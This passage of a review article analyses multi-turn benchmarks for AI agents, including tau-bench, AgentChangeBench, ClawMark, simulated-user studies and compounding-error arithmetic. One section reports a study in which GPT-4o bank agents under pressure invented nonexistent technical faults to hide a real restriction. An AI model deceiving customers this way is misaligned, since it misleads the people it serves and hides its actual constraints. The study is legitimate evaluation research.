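Python was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving the code almost perfectly. This fits EvoCode-Bench's finding that regressions are a minority of failures, although the documents in DELEGATE-52 are much shorter than most codebases. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000.

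Every edit takes place in a new session, so the damage carries over only through the document and can't be caused by a confusing chat history. Tools that let the model read files and run code didn't help. GPT 5.4 scored 68.3% with them and 71.5% without, and three older GPT models also did worse with the tools. However, Laban and colleagues used a basic scaffold, and the models often rewrote whole files instead of changing only the relevant lines.

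## Tool-using agents when the user's goal or the environment changes

In the coding tests, the files stay as the agent left them until it edits them again. An agent in customer service or office work has less control because it has to follow a company's rules, only the customer knows some of what it needs to know, and other people may change the records between its turns. Agents now score well on tau-bench, the best-known test of this work, in which the customer's goal stays the same. They do much worse on newer tests in which something changes outside their control, although those tests also differ in other ways.

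### A customer, a policy and a database

Tau-bench dates from June 2024 and has 165 tasks, 115 in online retail and 50 at an airline. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. The agent has a written policy and tools that read or change the company's database.

In one airline task, the customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If that isn't possible, the customer wants to cancel the ticket and book a new one. Changing the flight would break the policy, which doesn't let anyone modify a basic economy ticket like this one. The customer can cancel the ticket only within 24 hours of booking and booked it about 21 hours ago, so the agent should refuse the change, cancel the ticket and book a new one.

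At the end, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. In some tasks it also checks that the agent told the customer certain facts. The customer reveals details gradually but has the same goal throughout, and even the fallback of cancelling is part of the original instruction.

### Succeeding every time

A company can't discard its failed conversations with customers, so tau-bench reports pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is

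pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

which is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. For an agent with 3 successes in 10 attempts, pass@2 was about 53%. Its pass^2 is 3/45, or about 7%.

The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of attempts. One always solves the same 80% of tasks and never the rest, so its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 80%. The other has an 80% chance on every task, so its pass@4 is 99.8%, but its pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The first agent is probably more useful to a company, because the company can learn which kinds of request to send to a person instead.

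### Customers who have to do some of the work

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools. The agent can enable roaming from the company's side, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the simulated phone. The agent has to find out what is wrong and talk the customer through the repair.

Barres and colleagues assembled these tasks from small faults. Each fault has functions that create it, repair it and check the result. Combining the faults gave 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. Because its choice of actions is restricted, the simulated customer follows its instructions more closely than the one in tau-bench's retail tasks.

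In the original experiments, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. Success rates were about 20 percentage points higher when an agent had all the tools and no customer to guide.

### Current scores and corrected tasks

That difficulty has largely disappeared for the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.3% on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* and leads its *Tau2 Retail* with 91.9%. Scores on the airline tasks are lower; OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* ranked GPT-5.1 first with 80.0% on November 20, 2026. A copy of that table at Shopot puts Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon between 78% and 80%. GPT-5.1 does about as well as these much newer models, so the airline tasks no longer separate strong models. OpenRouter uses them to compare the providers that run the models.

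Faulty tasks held scores down for a long time. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every task and estimated that errors limited scores to about 70% on airline and 92% on retail. In one retail task, the answer key required exchanging an item for an identical one, which the policy forbids. In one airline task, it required giving a customer $150 for a delay, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. The instructions were also too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the account had two.

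Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and tested three models on both versions, with three runs each. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved before and after the corrections.

| Model | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 → 78.9 | 77.1 → 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 → 72.1 | 73.3 → 82.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3 → 58.5 | 64.3 → 66.9 |

GPT-5 was last of the three on the original airline tasks and first on the corrected ones, so the faults had distorted the ranking as well as the scores. Researchers at Princeton University removed the faulty tasks instead of repairing them. Their *Benchmark* page for the original airline set lists 24 of the 50 tasks as faulty and shows a best accuracy of 58.8%, compared with 83.1% on the page for the remaining 26 tasks. In December 2025, Princeton also removed one scaffold's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard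 because the examples in the scaffold's prompt included tasks from the test.

Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announces a new version of the benchmark the company maintains, with corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* dates the release to March 2026, and Future AGI counts more than 75 corrected tasks. Scores from before and after these corrections aren't comparable. The new version also has a harder banking domain, in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. At launch the best model, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the banking tasks, and only 40% when given the right documents at the start.

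### Customers who move to another goal

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated customer a list of goals instead of one. It has 315 tasks (165 in retail, 100 at an airline and 50 at a bank), many of which reuse tau2-bench scenarios. The paper also reports 2,835 task sequences, which is nine times 315, presumably because each of the three models tested attempted every task three times.

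In one task, a bank customer asks the agent to unlock a card and then wants to dispute a $149.99 charge. The customer moves to the next goal after four turns on the current one, after a helpful step, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else. These switches are fairly gentle because the customer often announces them and the previous request may already be finished.

Rana and colleagues use four metrics:

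- Task success gives partial credit: 0.25 × communication + 0.45 × actions + 0.30 × conduct. Conduct covers rules such as verifying the customer's identity before unlocking a card.
- Tool efficiency is 0.6 × (share of tool calls that run successfully) + 0.4 × (share of calls with valid inputs).
- Redundancy is the share of tool calls that repeat an identical call within three turns, or that go beyond two calls to the same function in a batch.
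- Recovery time is the number of turns after a switch until the agent acknowledges the new goal, first calls a relevant tool, and achieves the goal.

For example, if the customer switches goals at turn 10 and the agent acknowledges the switch at turn 12, calls a relevant tool at turn 13 and finishes at turn 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns.

Another metric, the recovery rate, counts a switch as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a person. A switch therefore still counts as recovered if the agent replies "Let's look at that charge" and then gets the dispute wrong. The table gives all results as percentages for the newly written tasks only.

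| Domain | Model | Success | Recovery | Redundant calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 59.5 | 92.2 | 13.5 |
| Airline | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.9 | 79.2 | 24.1 |
| Airline | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0 | 48.6 | 14.5 |
| Retail | GPT-4o | 50.7 | 88.0 | 89.1 |
| Retail | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.6 | 89.5 | 65.4 |
| Retail | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 53.5 | 66.5 |

GPT-4o recovered from 88.0% of switches in retail, but 89.1% of its tool calls were redundant. Rana and colleagues attribute this to identical lookups in neighbouring turns. The metric may overstate the redundancy, because an agent that looks up four different orders for one customer also exceeds the metric's limit of two calls. Recovery also does not reliably predict success. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o detected more switches than Claude but had a lower success score.

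Repeated lookups mostly add time and expense. In tau-bench, Cuadron and colleagues compared the number of steps in each run with the number in the correct solution. Each extra or missing step that changed data cut the odds of success by 55–96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 1–19%. The difference is partly due to the test's design, because the verifier compares databases and lookups don't change them. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) proposes a finer measure of efficiency. Its benchmark has 191 tasks, each with a map of the evidence an agent may need, and gives credit for calls that obtain this evidence or make it possible to obtain.

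AgentChangeBench doesn't establish how much a goal switch hurts performance. Rana and colleagues report that the new tasks are harder than those taken from tau2-bench, but the two sets differ in more than the switch, and the results are mixed. On airline tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was lower on the new set (59.5% compared with 64.8%), while Claude's was higher (69.9% compared with 60.4%). The three models tested are also old by now.

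### Real support tickets

Real customers don't work through a list of goals. *CIRRUSBENCH* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses past conversations between customers and human support staff at a cloud-computing service. The benchmark has 1,500 tasks that need no tools and 425 that do, all from tickets that the staff resolved. About half of the 1,500 include screenshots, which Yu and colleagues converted to text, keeping irrelevant details such as the time and the battery level.

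When a customer had sent several messages in a row, Yu and colleagues merged them, so a turn is one customer query and one reply. A language model then marked the checkpoints, the turns at which the human assistant had to decide something, for example whether to ask a question, use a tool or propose a solution. The test runs as follows:

1. The agent receives the conversation so far, the customer's next message and up to five reference documents. If it calls a tool, it gets the result that the tool returned in the original ticket.
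2. A judge model compares the agent's reply with the human assistant's. A good reply may also cover later checkpoints, in which case the agent skips them.
3. When the reply fails to match a checkpoint, another check determines whether the customer's next recorded message would still make sense. If it would, the conversation continues. If not, it ends.

The main scores are the share of tasks the agent resolves and the average share of checkpoints it passes. GPT-5 did best of the nine models, resolving 23.8% of tasks without tools and 16.7% of tasks with tools. It passed an average of 44.0% and 39.8% of checkpoints, respectively.

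The agent's success rate fell with the number of checkpoints, from 45.8% of tasks with one checkpoint to 28.1% with two, 17.4% with three and 9.2% with four. Yu and colleagues attribute this to early errors that propagate and compound. But an agent with a constant 55% chance of passing each checkpoint would resolve 55%, 30%, 17% and 9% of these tasks, which is close to the actual results, so the decline could occur even if the agent didn't get worse as the conversation went on.

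The models did worst where the human assistant had asked the customer for information, because they tended to propose a solution immediately. Herlihy and colleagues found similar behaviour with vague chatbot queries. But matching a human's reply is a strict standard, because a different reply might also have solved the problem. The judge model can also be wrong. It agreed with human experts on 91.5% of 141 test cases.

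### When the office changes overnight

In tau-bench and CirrusBench, little happens outside the conversation. The ClawMark benchmark (*CLAWMARK*, 2026) tests agents as office assistants, with files and messages that change even when the agent is not working. Each turn is one simulated working day, in which the agent gets a morning message and works with files, email, a calendar, a knowledge base and a spreadsheet. Each of the 100 tasks lasts two to six days and comes from one of 13 kinds of work, such as insurance, journalism or human resources.

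The test software changes these services between days. It announces some changes in the morning message (loud events) and makes others without telling the agent (silent changes). On average, a little under half of the changes in a task are silent. A silent change need not be a reveal, a revision or a switch, because the user may want the same thing as before even though facts that were correct the previous day may now be wrong.

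In one task, an agent handles a ¥1.2 million insurance claim for a warehouse fire. One morning, without notice, a new sensor log from the warehouse and a new entry in the access log appear, and the figures in the rate table change. An agent that relies on the rates it read earlier will use outdated figures. The agent also must not approve or reject the claim before the fire department's final report arrives.

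Programs check the state of the services after each day, with 1,537 checks in total and about 15 per task. The main score gives partial credit:

score = (total weight of checks passed) / (total weight of all checks).

A stricter score, Task Success, is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes every check.

| Model | Score | Task Success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.8 | 14.0 |
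| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0 | 9.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.4 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 57.2 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.0 | 0.0 |

Each model ran only once, so the order of the top three could easily change in a second run. The paper dates from April 2026, and several of these companies have released stronger models since.

On the 73 tasks that last three days, six of the seven models scored lower on the second day than on the first. Opus 4.6 fell from 80.6 to 69.0 and Sonnet 4.6 from 83.1 to 72.6, and neither returned to its first-day score by the third day. *CLAWMARK* links the drop to the first outside changes, which arrive on the second day. These changes are a plausible cause, but the work and the checks also differ on the second day, and no version of the tasks omits the overnight changes.

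The results for individual checks are more direct evidence. Agents failed 56.5% of the checks on whether they had noticed a silent change, compared with 31.6% of all checks. But there were only 45 such checks per model, and they account for about 5% of all failures. Agents also failed 53.6% of the checks on whether they had entered a result in the right service, a more ordinary problem that accounts for about three times as many failures.

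### Tools that stop working without notice

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, changed the tools instead of the information. The design follows the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a psychological test in which people sort cards by a hidden rule, are told whether each choice was right, and have to notice when the rule changes.

Ye's agents use three interchangeable groups of tools, A, B and C, to arrange meetings. Each group has five tools, and only one group works at any time. The others return only a failure message, and the tool descriptions don't indicate which group is reliable. Each complete run has 90 turns, and each turn is one user request.

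Group A works for the first 15 turns, and then group B replaces it. After turn 40, Ye splits the run into three copies with the same history. A works again in the first copy, B continues in the second, and C works for the first time in the third. Each copy splits again after turn 65. The copy in which B continues is a control, which makes the effect of a change much easier to isolate than in AgentChangeBench or ClawMark.

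To measure how well an agent concentrates on the working tools, Ye takes s, the share of its calls that go to the working group, and multiplies the shares from the periods after each scheduled change:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K.

This set-shifting accuracy differs from task completion. A turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working tool, uses the supporting tools the task needs and does nothing the user hasn't asked for. An agent that tries all three groups in every turn can complete every task, but its share is only 1/3 each time, so its accuracy after two periods is 1/9, or about 0.11.

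The table gives the percentage of turns completed after the first split, from 16 runs per model.

| Model | B carries on | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |

Every model had trouble with a tool group that had never worked before. GPT-5.5 lost 11 points compared with the control, and the others lost 28 to 41. Many of their failures came from turns when they never called the group that worked, even though the other tools kept failing. GPT-5.5 usually called several groups, which kept its completion rate high and its accuracy low. It completed far more turns than DeepSeek, but its accuracy after the change to C was 0.14, compared with DeepSeek's 0.38. Extra calls slow an agent down but also protect it when a tool fails. Ye therefore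 recommends reporting completion and concentration separately.

GPT-5.5 completed 69% of turns when C first worked after turn 65, following a return to A, compared with 87% at the earlier change. DeepSeek and Gemini also did worse at the later change, while MiMo did slightly better. Ye finds that the number of earlier changes has little effect on the share of calls that go to the working group. Still, these completion rates suggest that a longer history of failure might make agents less willing to try a tool again.

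Ye told the agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. This instruction raised GPT-5.5's average accuracy from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, and both models stopped missing the new group. MiMo and Gemini hardly improved. Ye links the difference to capability, because GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek score higher on a general index, but four models are too few to be sure.

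The wording of tool descriptions also mattered. In a separate test with five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, and about one when they presented them as competing providers. Some apparent failures to adapt may therefore be reasonable readings of the descriptions.

### Constraints that cannot all be met

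Most of the tests described so far have a solution, and the designers of the travel and household tests took care to keep their constraints compatible. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, studied what happens when no reply can satisfy all of an agent's rules. They began this work after a banking agent in an early deployment test seemed to invent error messages when a user pressured it.

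In controlled experiments by Rodríguez and colleagues, GPT-4o agents played bank staff. Their instructions required them to help the customer, stay in their role and keep their restrictions secret, while another rule blocked what the customer wanted. A second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then removed the agent's honest options one by one, such as admitting to being an AI or referring the customer elsewhere.

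While the agent still had honest options, it used them, and the researchers recorded no invented obstacles in 360 turns. Once most of those options were gone, it began to blame nonexistent technical problems instead of naming the real restriction in six of eight 60-turn sessions. Each of those six sessions contained between one and 30 such replies.

These rates come from one older model in conversations designed to leave it no honest reply, so they don't apply to ordinary use. Rodríguez and colleagues call the behaviour spontaneous, which is too strong for the harsher conditions, because some of the added instructions hinted at evasion or gave examples of it. Hints alone weren't enough to produce the behaviour, however, since the agent invented nothing in the milder conditions that included them.

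These conditions are common enough to take seriously, since a company may well tell its agent to be helpful, stay in character and not discuss its internal rules, and then have a database go down. The results suggest that an easy precaution is to always let the agent say it can't help and pass the customer to a person. AgentChangeBench doesn't count a goal switch as recovered if the agent does this. Tau-bench's database check would also miss the invented excuses, because the database stays unchanged whether the agent makes up a system fault or explains the real rule.

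## What the gap between single-round and multi-turn scores shows

On EvoCode-Bench, Opus-4.7 solved 76.7% of rounds when it started from a reference state, but earned 54.0% of the credit when it built on its own work. Its own code may have made later rounds harder, but the gap could also come from compounding, the number of attempts, the simulated user or the scoring. Few tests can distinguish between these causes.

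The main test designs differ in what they hold constant and in what happens after a failure. Some coding tests stop at the first failed round, while others continue from whatever files the agent left, as in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026). *SWE-CI* (2026) also continues, but it derives each new requirement from the difference between the agent's current code and a fixed target codebase, so an agent's mistakes change its next requirement.

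| Test | Held fixed | User | What the test checks | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint decay | Required behaviour | One prompt | Behaviour and structure, once | Partial credit, but zero for a broken rule |
| Sharded simulation | Information in the task | Language model or script | Every answer attempt | User reveals the next detail |
| Evolving intent | Final task and its verifier | Script | Last answer only | Conversation continues |
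| Flex-TravelPlanner | Full set of constraints | Script | Constraints met by the last plan | Conversation continues |
| tau-bench | Customer's goal and company policy | Language model | Final database, once | No credit |
| AgentChangeBench | Customer's list of goals | Language model | Actions, communication and conduct | Customer moves to the next goal |
| EvoCode-Bench, MT@4 | Series of requests | Script | All current requirements, every round | Test ends |
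| EvoCode-Bench, SR | Correct earlier work | Script | All current requirements, one round | Next round has its own reference state |
| SlopCodeBench | Series of specifications | Script | Old and new requirements, every round | Next round starts from the agent's code |
| *SWE-CI* | Target codebase | Requirements derived from current code | Unit tests, repeatedly | Next requirement reflects the failure |

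### How much compounding explains

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of passing every round, regardless of what it built earlier. Under fail-stop scoring, an attempt earns credit for round i only if it passes every round up to i, which has a probability of pⁱ. The expected score on a task with N rounds is therefore

one attempt: (p + p² + … + pᴺ) / N.

With four independent attempts, the probability that at least one of them passes round i is 1 − (1 − pⁱ)⁴, so

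best of four: (1/N) × Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pⁱ)⁴].

EvoCode-Bench has about nine rounds per task. If an agent's chance of passing each round is 0.767, Opus-4.7's single-round score, and credit stops at the first failure, one attempt earns about 33% of the credit on average and the best of four attempts earns about 69%. This assumes that the rounds are independent.

The observed 54.0% lies between the two. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that fails a round once will often fail it again. If all four attempts always failed at the same point, the extra three would add nothing and the score would stay at 33%. An agent whose attempts are partly correlated could therefore score 54% even if its own code did no harm, so the gap alone is not evidence of harm.

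For the weakest agents, the formula predicts scores that are too high. Qwen3.5-397B had an SR of 44.1%, which implies a score of 8.8% with a single attempt, but it scored only 4.6% with four. A difficult first round is at least as likely to explain this as harm from earlier work. Shen and colleagues start every task with a substantial piece of software to build. With one attempt, agents passed round 1 from scratch less often than they passed rounds 3 to 8 from a reference state. A hard first round lowers SR only a little, but under fail-stop scoring it can make an agent fail the whole task. Failures in round 1 can't result from harm done by earlier work, because there is no earlier work in that round.

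Shen and colleagues argue that accumulated work must matter because MT@4 is higher than SR in round 1 but lower from round 2 onward, despite the advantage of four attempts. Compounding could produce much the same pattern. If an agent had a 55% chance of passing each round, at least one of four independent attempts would pass round 1 96% of the time, but at least one would pass all three of the first rounds only 52% of the time. If the attempts tended to fail in the same places, MT@4 would fall below the single-round rate of 55% sooner.

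### Rounds that no agent attempted

In a stronger-looking result, Shen and colleagues report that agents could solve 12,111 of their 21,234 failed multi-turn rounds (57.0%) when they started from a reference state.

But most of these rounds seem to be ones that the agent never attempted. Under fail-stop scoring, each failed attempt contains only one round that the agent tried and failed. Another part of the paper's appendix counts 3,342 failed attempts. The other 17,892 rounds, or 84%, must then be later rounds that received an automatic zero. The paper doesn't say this outright, but its other counts agree. Round 7 contributes 2,931 failures to the total, while an analysis of token use finds only 54 failing runs at round 6. (The counts include resumed and fragmented runs, so they are larger than the 1,352 attempts that the design calls for.)

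A round that nobody attempted is not evidence that an agent's code did damage, and including it in the 57.0% only repeats the agent's SR. As a rough check, one can weight the average SR of the top, middle and bottom groups of agents by each group's number of failed attempts. This gives 58%, almost the same as the reported figure.

The share of solvable failures rises from 15.0% in round 1 to 55.6% in round 3 and over 80% after round 12, which Shen and colleagues interpret as a growing penalty for accumulated work. But every round 1 failure follows an actual attempt, and the agent starts from the same files in both tests, so the 15.0% only shows how often another try succeeds. In later rounds, a growing share of the counted failures are rounds that agents never reached.

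Shen and colleagues also report higher shares for corrections (73.5%) and conflicts (67.1%) than for extensions (59.4%). Unattempted rounds affect these figures too. All three shares are above the overall 57.0%, so the breakdown must leave out many of the failed rounds.

Restricting the analysis to the 3,342 real failures would help but would not be enough. An agent with a 70% chance of passing a round from any workspace would pass 70% of its failed rounds on a second try, whether or not the researchers replaced its code.

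### A comparison that would isolate the harm

A fair test would take only the rounds that an agent reached, then run each one from two starting points:

harm at round i = (pass rate from the reference state) − (pass rate from the agent's own state).

Suppose 100 workspaces have passed the first four rounds of their tasks. If agents pass round 5 in 80 of these workspaces, but in 90 when starting from the reference states for the same tasks, then building on their own code lowers their pass rate by 10 percentage points. Both starting points need the same number of new attempts. Existing averages can't replace this comparison, because the attempts that reach later rounds come mostly from strong agents or easy tasks.

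EvoCode-Bench's software saves the workspace and conversation after each round, so researchers could run this test without building a new benchmark. They could also combine the agent's own files with a new conversation to find out whether any harm comes from the code or the chat history.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) uses a similar design for chains of 20 requests. In one condition, the agent builds on its own code, retrying each earlier request until the code passes that request's tests. In another, it builds on code by the original developers that passed the same tests. Both conditions use the same instructions, budget and grader, so any difference in results should come from who wrote the code. In a separate condition, the chain continues after an undetected failure, and the paper counts only failures of the new request's own tests.

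Other recent tests address parts of the problem. *SWE-Residual* (2026) starts an agent in a workspace that contains another agent's earlier attempt at the same task. *FeatureArc* (2026) compares how an agent behaves after passed and failed stages, although difficult features could cause both the first failure and later ones. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the best model solved only 18.5% of whole tasks. The paper leaves a version with reference solutions for the earlier steps to future work, so its results can't yet separate the effect of accumulated errors from that of difficult steps.

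### Attempts, limits, samples and wording

Measured gaps are often too small because models get more attempts in the multi-turn setting. If SR allowed four attempts, as MT@4 does, or if a model given the full instruction had as many tries as in a sharded conversation, the single-round scores would rise and the gaps would widen.

Limits on tool calls can lower multi-turn scores, as they probably did for the three models that scored zero on the seven-turn version of SWE-bench. But a limit per turn can help an agent in a longer conversation by allowing it more calls in total. The safest approach is to report how many runs ended at a limit and repeat those runs with a higher one.

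Small samples make many of the published gaps uncertain. EvoCode-Bench has 227 rounds, but rounds within a task depend on each other, so the number of tasks, 26, is a better estimate of the sample size for MT@4. If scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 35 points, their average would have a standard error of about 7 points.

Converting a single-round task into a conversation can also change its wording. The gap may then partly reflect how well a language model rewrote the task, unless researchers also test the reworded pieces in one message. Laban and colleagues ran this test, but Tack and colleagues did not.

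### Simulated users and real people

A single-round test has no simulated user, so any error by the simulator affects only the multi-turn score. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) measured how well simulated users could replace people in rating assistants. In 909 conversations, 107 people worked with nine models on math problems or documents and then rated the models. Simulated users then had conversations of the same kind, which another language model rated.

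Dou and colleagues divided the ratings for each task into 27 groups, by model and by difficulty or document type, and calculated the rank correlation between the simulated and human results. Simulators without a personal profile reached 0.61 for math and 0.55 for documents. When the prompt described a real person's knowledge, preferences or style, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70. These simulations cost less than 3% as much as the human study.

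These results are encouraging for ranking models, but they may be a little too high. Each profile came from the same conversation that the simulator was meant to reproduce, so it might have included hints about how that conversation went. A high rank correlation also doesn't mean that the simulated success rates are accurate, and they need to be accurate to measure the gap between single-round and multi-turn scores.

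In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the success rates directly by having 451 people play the customers in all 165 tau-bench tasks and comparing them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

The simulators were more polite than humans and volunteered more information. For example, 29.0% of human messages were short, compared with only 1.0% of GPT-4o's. A prompt based on these findings made one simulator more humanlike in some respects but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6.

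Four models trained for role-playing or user simulation instead lowered the agent's success below the human level. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) interprets lower scores with one of these simulators, UserLM, as a sign of greater realism. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that UserLM sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. A lower score can therefore mean that the simulator is more realistic or that it is worse at playing a customer.

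Changing the simulated user can affect scores as much as changing the agent. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and varied only the simulated user. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. This 15.2-point spread is about as large as the drops in models' scores on school arithmetic when the user's intent evolved, although those conversations were scripted.

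In 24.4% of the agent's successes, the simulated user had broken its instructions, usually by giving information before the agent asked for it, such as a name and phone number in its first message. Giving information early lowered the success rate by only about 4 points on average, but in successful conversations the agent made one fewer tool call and got the same score even though it had less to find out. The simulated user abandoned or changed its goal much less often, but when it did, the success rate fell by about 52 points.

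A simulator's average success rate can also be close to the rate with real people even when its rates at individual difficulty levels are far off. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks on which GPT-4o, playing both agent and customer, had succeeded in anywhere from zero to five of five runs. The tasks were chosen so that the simulated success rate averaged 50%. With people in the United States as customers, the rate was 45.2%, about 5 points lower. But with these customers the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs. The error averaged 15.1 points across the six difficulty levels.

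Some of this error comes from the way the tasks were selected. A task with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so the agent probably failed some of the supposedly impossible tasks by chance. Task selection doesn't affect the differences between groups of people in this way. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a single simulated user can't represent both groups.

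Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared user simulators with 483 human conversations and found that the simulators that sounded most human weren't always the ones that best reproduced the agent's successes and failures. Similarly, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, used about 1,000 real chatbot conversations and found that simulated users had trouble reproducing the friction that real users cause, which could make test results too optimistic.

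Existing checks on simulators also miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested four sets of checks on ten deliberately introduced faults, such as approving broken work or pursuing the wrong goal. The four sets detected six, five, six and none of the ten faults. None detected when the simulated user favoured one agent. A new set detected all ten, but its designers already knew which faults to look for. When they tested six simulators on 351 real sessions, no simulator was best on all three measures: ranking agents, matching users' collective behaviour, and preserving each person's goals and style.

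If simulated customers are too cooperative, the gap between single-round and multi-turn scores would probably be larger with real people. But this doesn't apply to every test, since the simulated user in sharded conversations may well be harder to work with than a person.

### Model judges and automatic checks

Random grading errors usually make a gap look smaller. If a judge accepts a share a of correct results and a share b of incorrect ones, then

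measured gap = (a − b) × true gap.

A judge that accepts 90% of correct results and 10% of incorrect ones would reduce a 20-point gap to 16 points if it makes errors at the same rates in both conditions. Equal error rates are doubtful when one condition has much longer transcripts. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a model judge gave simulated conversations an average quality score of 0.851, compared with 0.772 for reference conversations, partly because the simulated ones were longer.

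Judges can also be too lenient. Jain and Sandhu found 54 phone-support conversations in which the simulated customer had skipped a required action on the phone. In 23 of them, the judge still marked every instruction as fulfilled. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated agents as much more human-like than people did, but was slightly stricter about whether the agents had completed the task.

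The results of automatic checks also differ from people's judgments. Participants in that study judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed tau-bench's check were successful, and that 33% of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check can be wrong because the study used the original tasks, many of which are faulty, and participants can be wrong because a customer can't see whether the agent changed the correct record.

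Judges are least reliable at identifying causes. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) found systematic bias in judges that see an agent's complete run. They suggest that such judges often reward steps that look relevant, whether or not those steps contributed to the result. A label such as "regression" can identify what broke in a failed round, but it doesn't establish that earlier turns caused the failure.

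### Failures that feedback can repair

Single-round tests can also underestimate what an agent could do with a user's help. Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, in *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, argue that they do so "severely". Their study, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses 55 programming tasks in which some requirements depend on others:

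score = (requirements met whose prerequisites are also met) / (all requirements).

In one task, the model has to load a set of tweets, clean them, convert the words to numbers, train a classifier and save its accuracy. If the program loads the wrong data, all five requirements fail, even if the code for the other four is correct. One hint about the data could raise the score from 0% to 100%.

After the first attempt, a second language model gives such hints, and the first model revises its program. The table shows the average percentage of requirements met when GPT-4.1-mini gave the hints.

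| Model | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 50.6 | 58.9 |
| o3-mini | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.8 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0 | 45.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 6.6 |

These results are too mixed to support the word "severely". Two models improved by 7 or 8 points, one barely changed, and two got worse. GPT-3.5 often failed to produce a complete program when asked to revise one. Most models gained very little when GPT-4o-mini gave the hints.

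The hints also contain more than ordinary feedback, because the model giving them has access to a correct solution. One hint includes the exact dataset, configuration and loading function to use. Hints helped most consistently with data and software setup problems, so some of the improvement came from supplying missing information, not from revealing hidden ability. The grading is also imperfect. The reference solutions met only 92.6% of the requirements, partly because some datasets were no longer available and partly because the judge made mistakes.

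StaminaBench provides better evidence that feedback can help agents correct failures, because retries helped GLM-5 far more when the feedback listed the failed checks than when it indicated only that something was wrong. Adding turns can lower a score when requirements are withheld or changed, and can raise it when feedback identifies what to fix.

### When rankings change

Compounding can create a large gap, but in the simple model above it can't change the order of the agents, because an agent with a higher chance of passing each round also has a higher fail-stop score. A change in rank therefore suggests more strongly than a gap does that the multi-turn test measures something different, provided the change is larger than chance would produce.

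On EvoCode-Bench, agents rank in nearly the same order by single-round score (SR) as by multi-turn score (MT@4). The rank correlation is 0.97 across twelve agents, leaving out MiMo-V2.5-Pro, whose SR looks faulty. Among these twelve, the only changes from SR to MT@4 are that Opus-4.6 falls from first to third, which could be due to chance, and two agents in the middle swap places.

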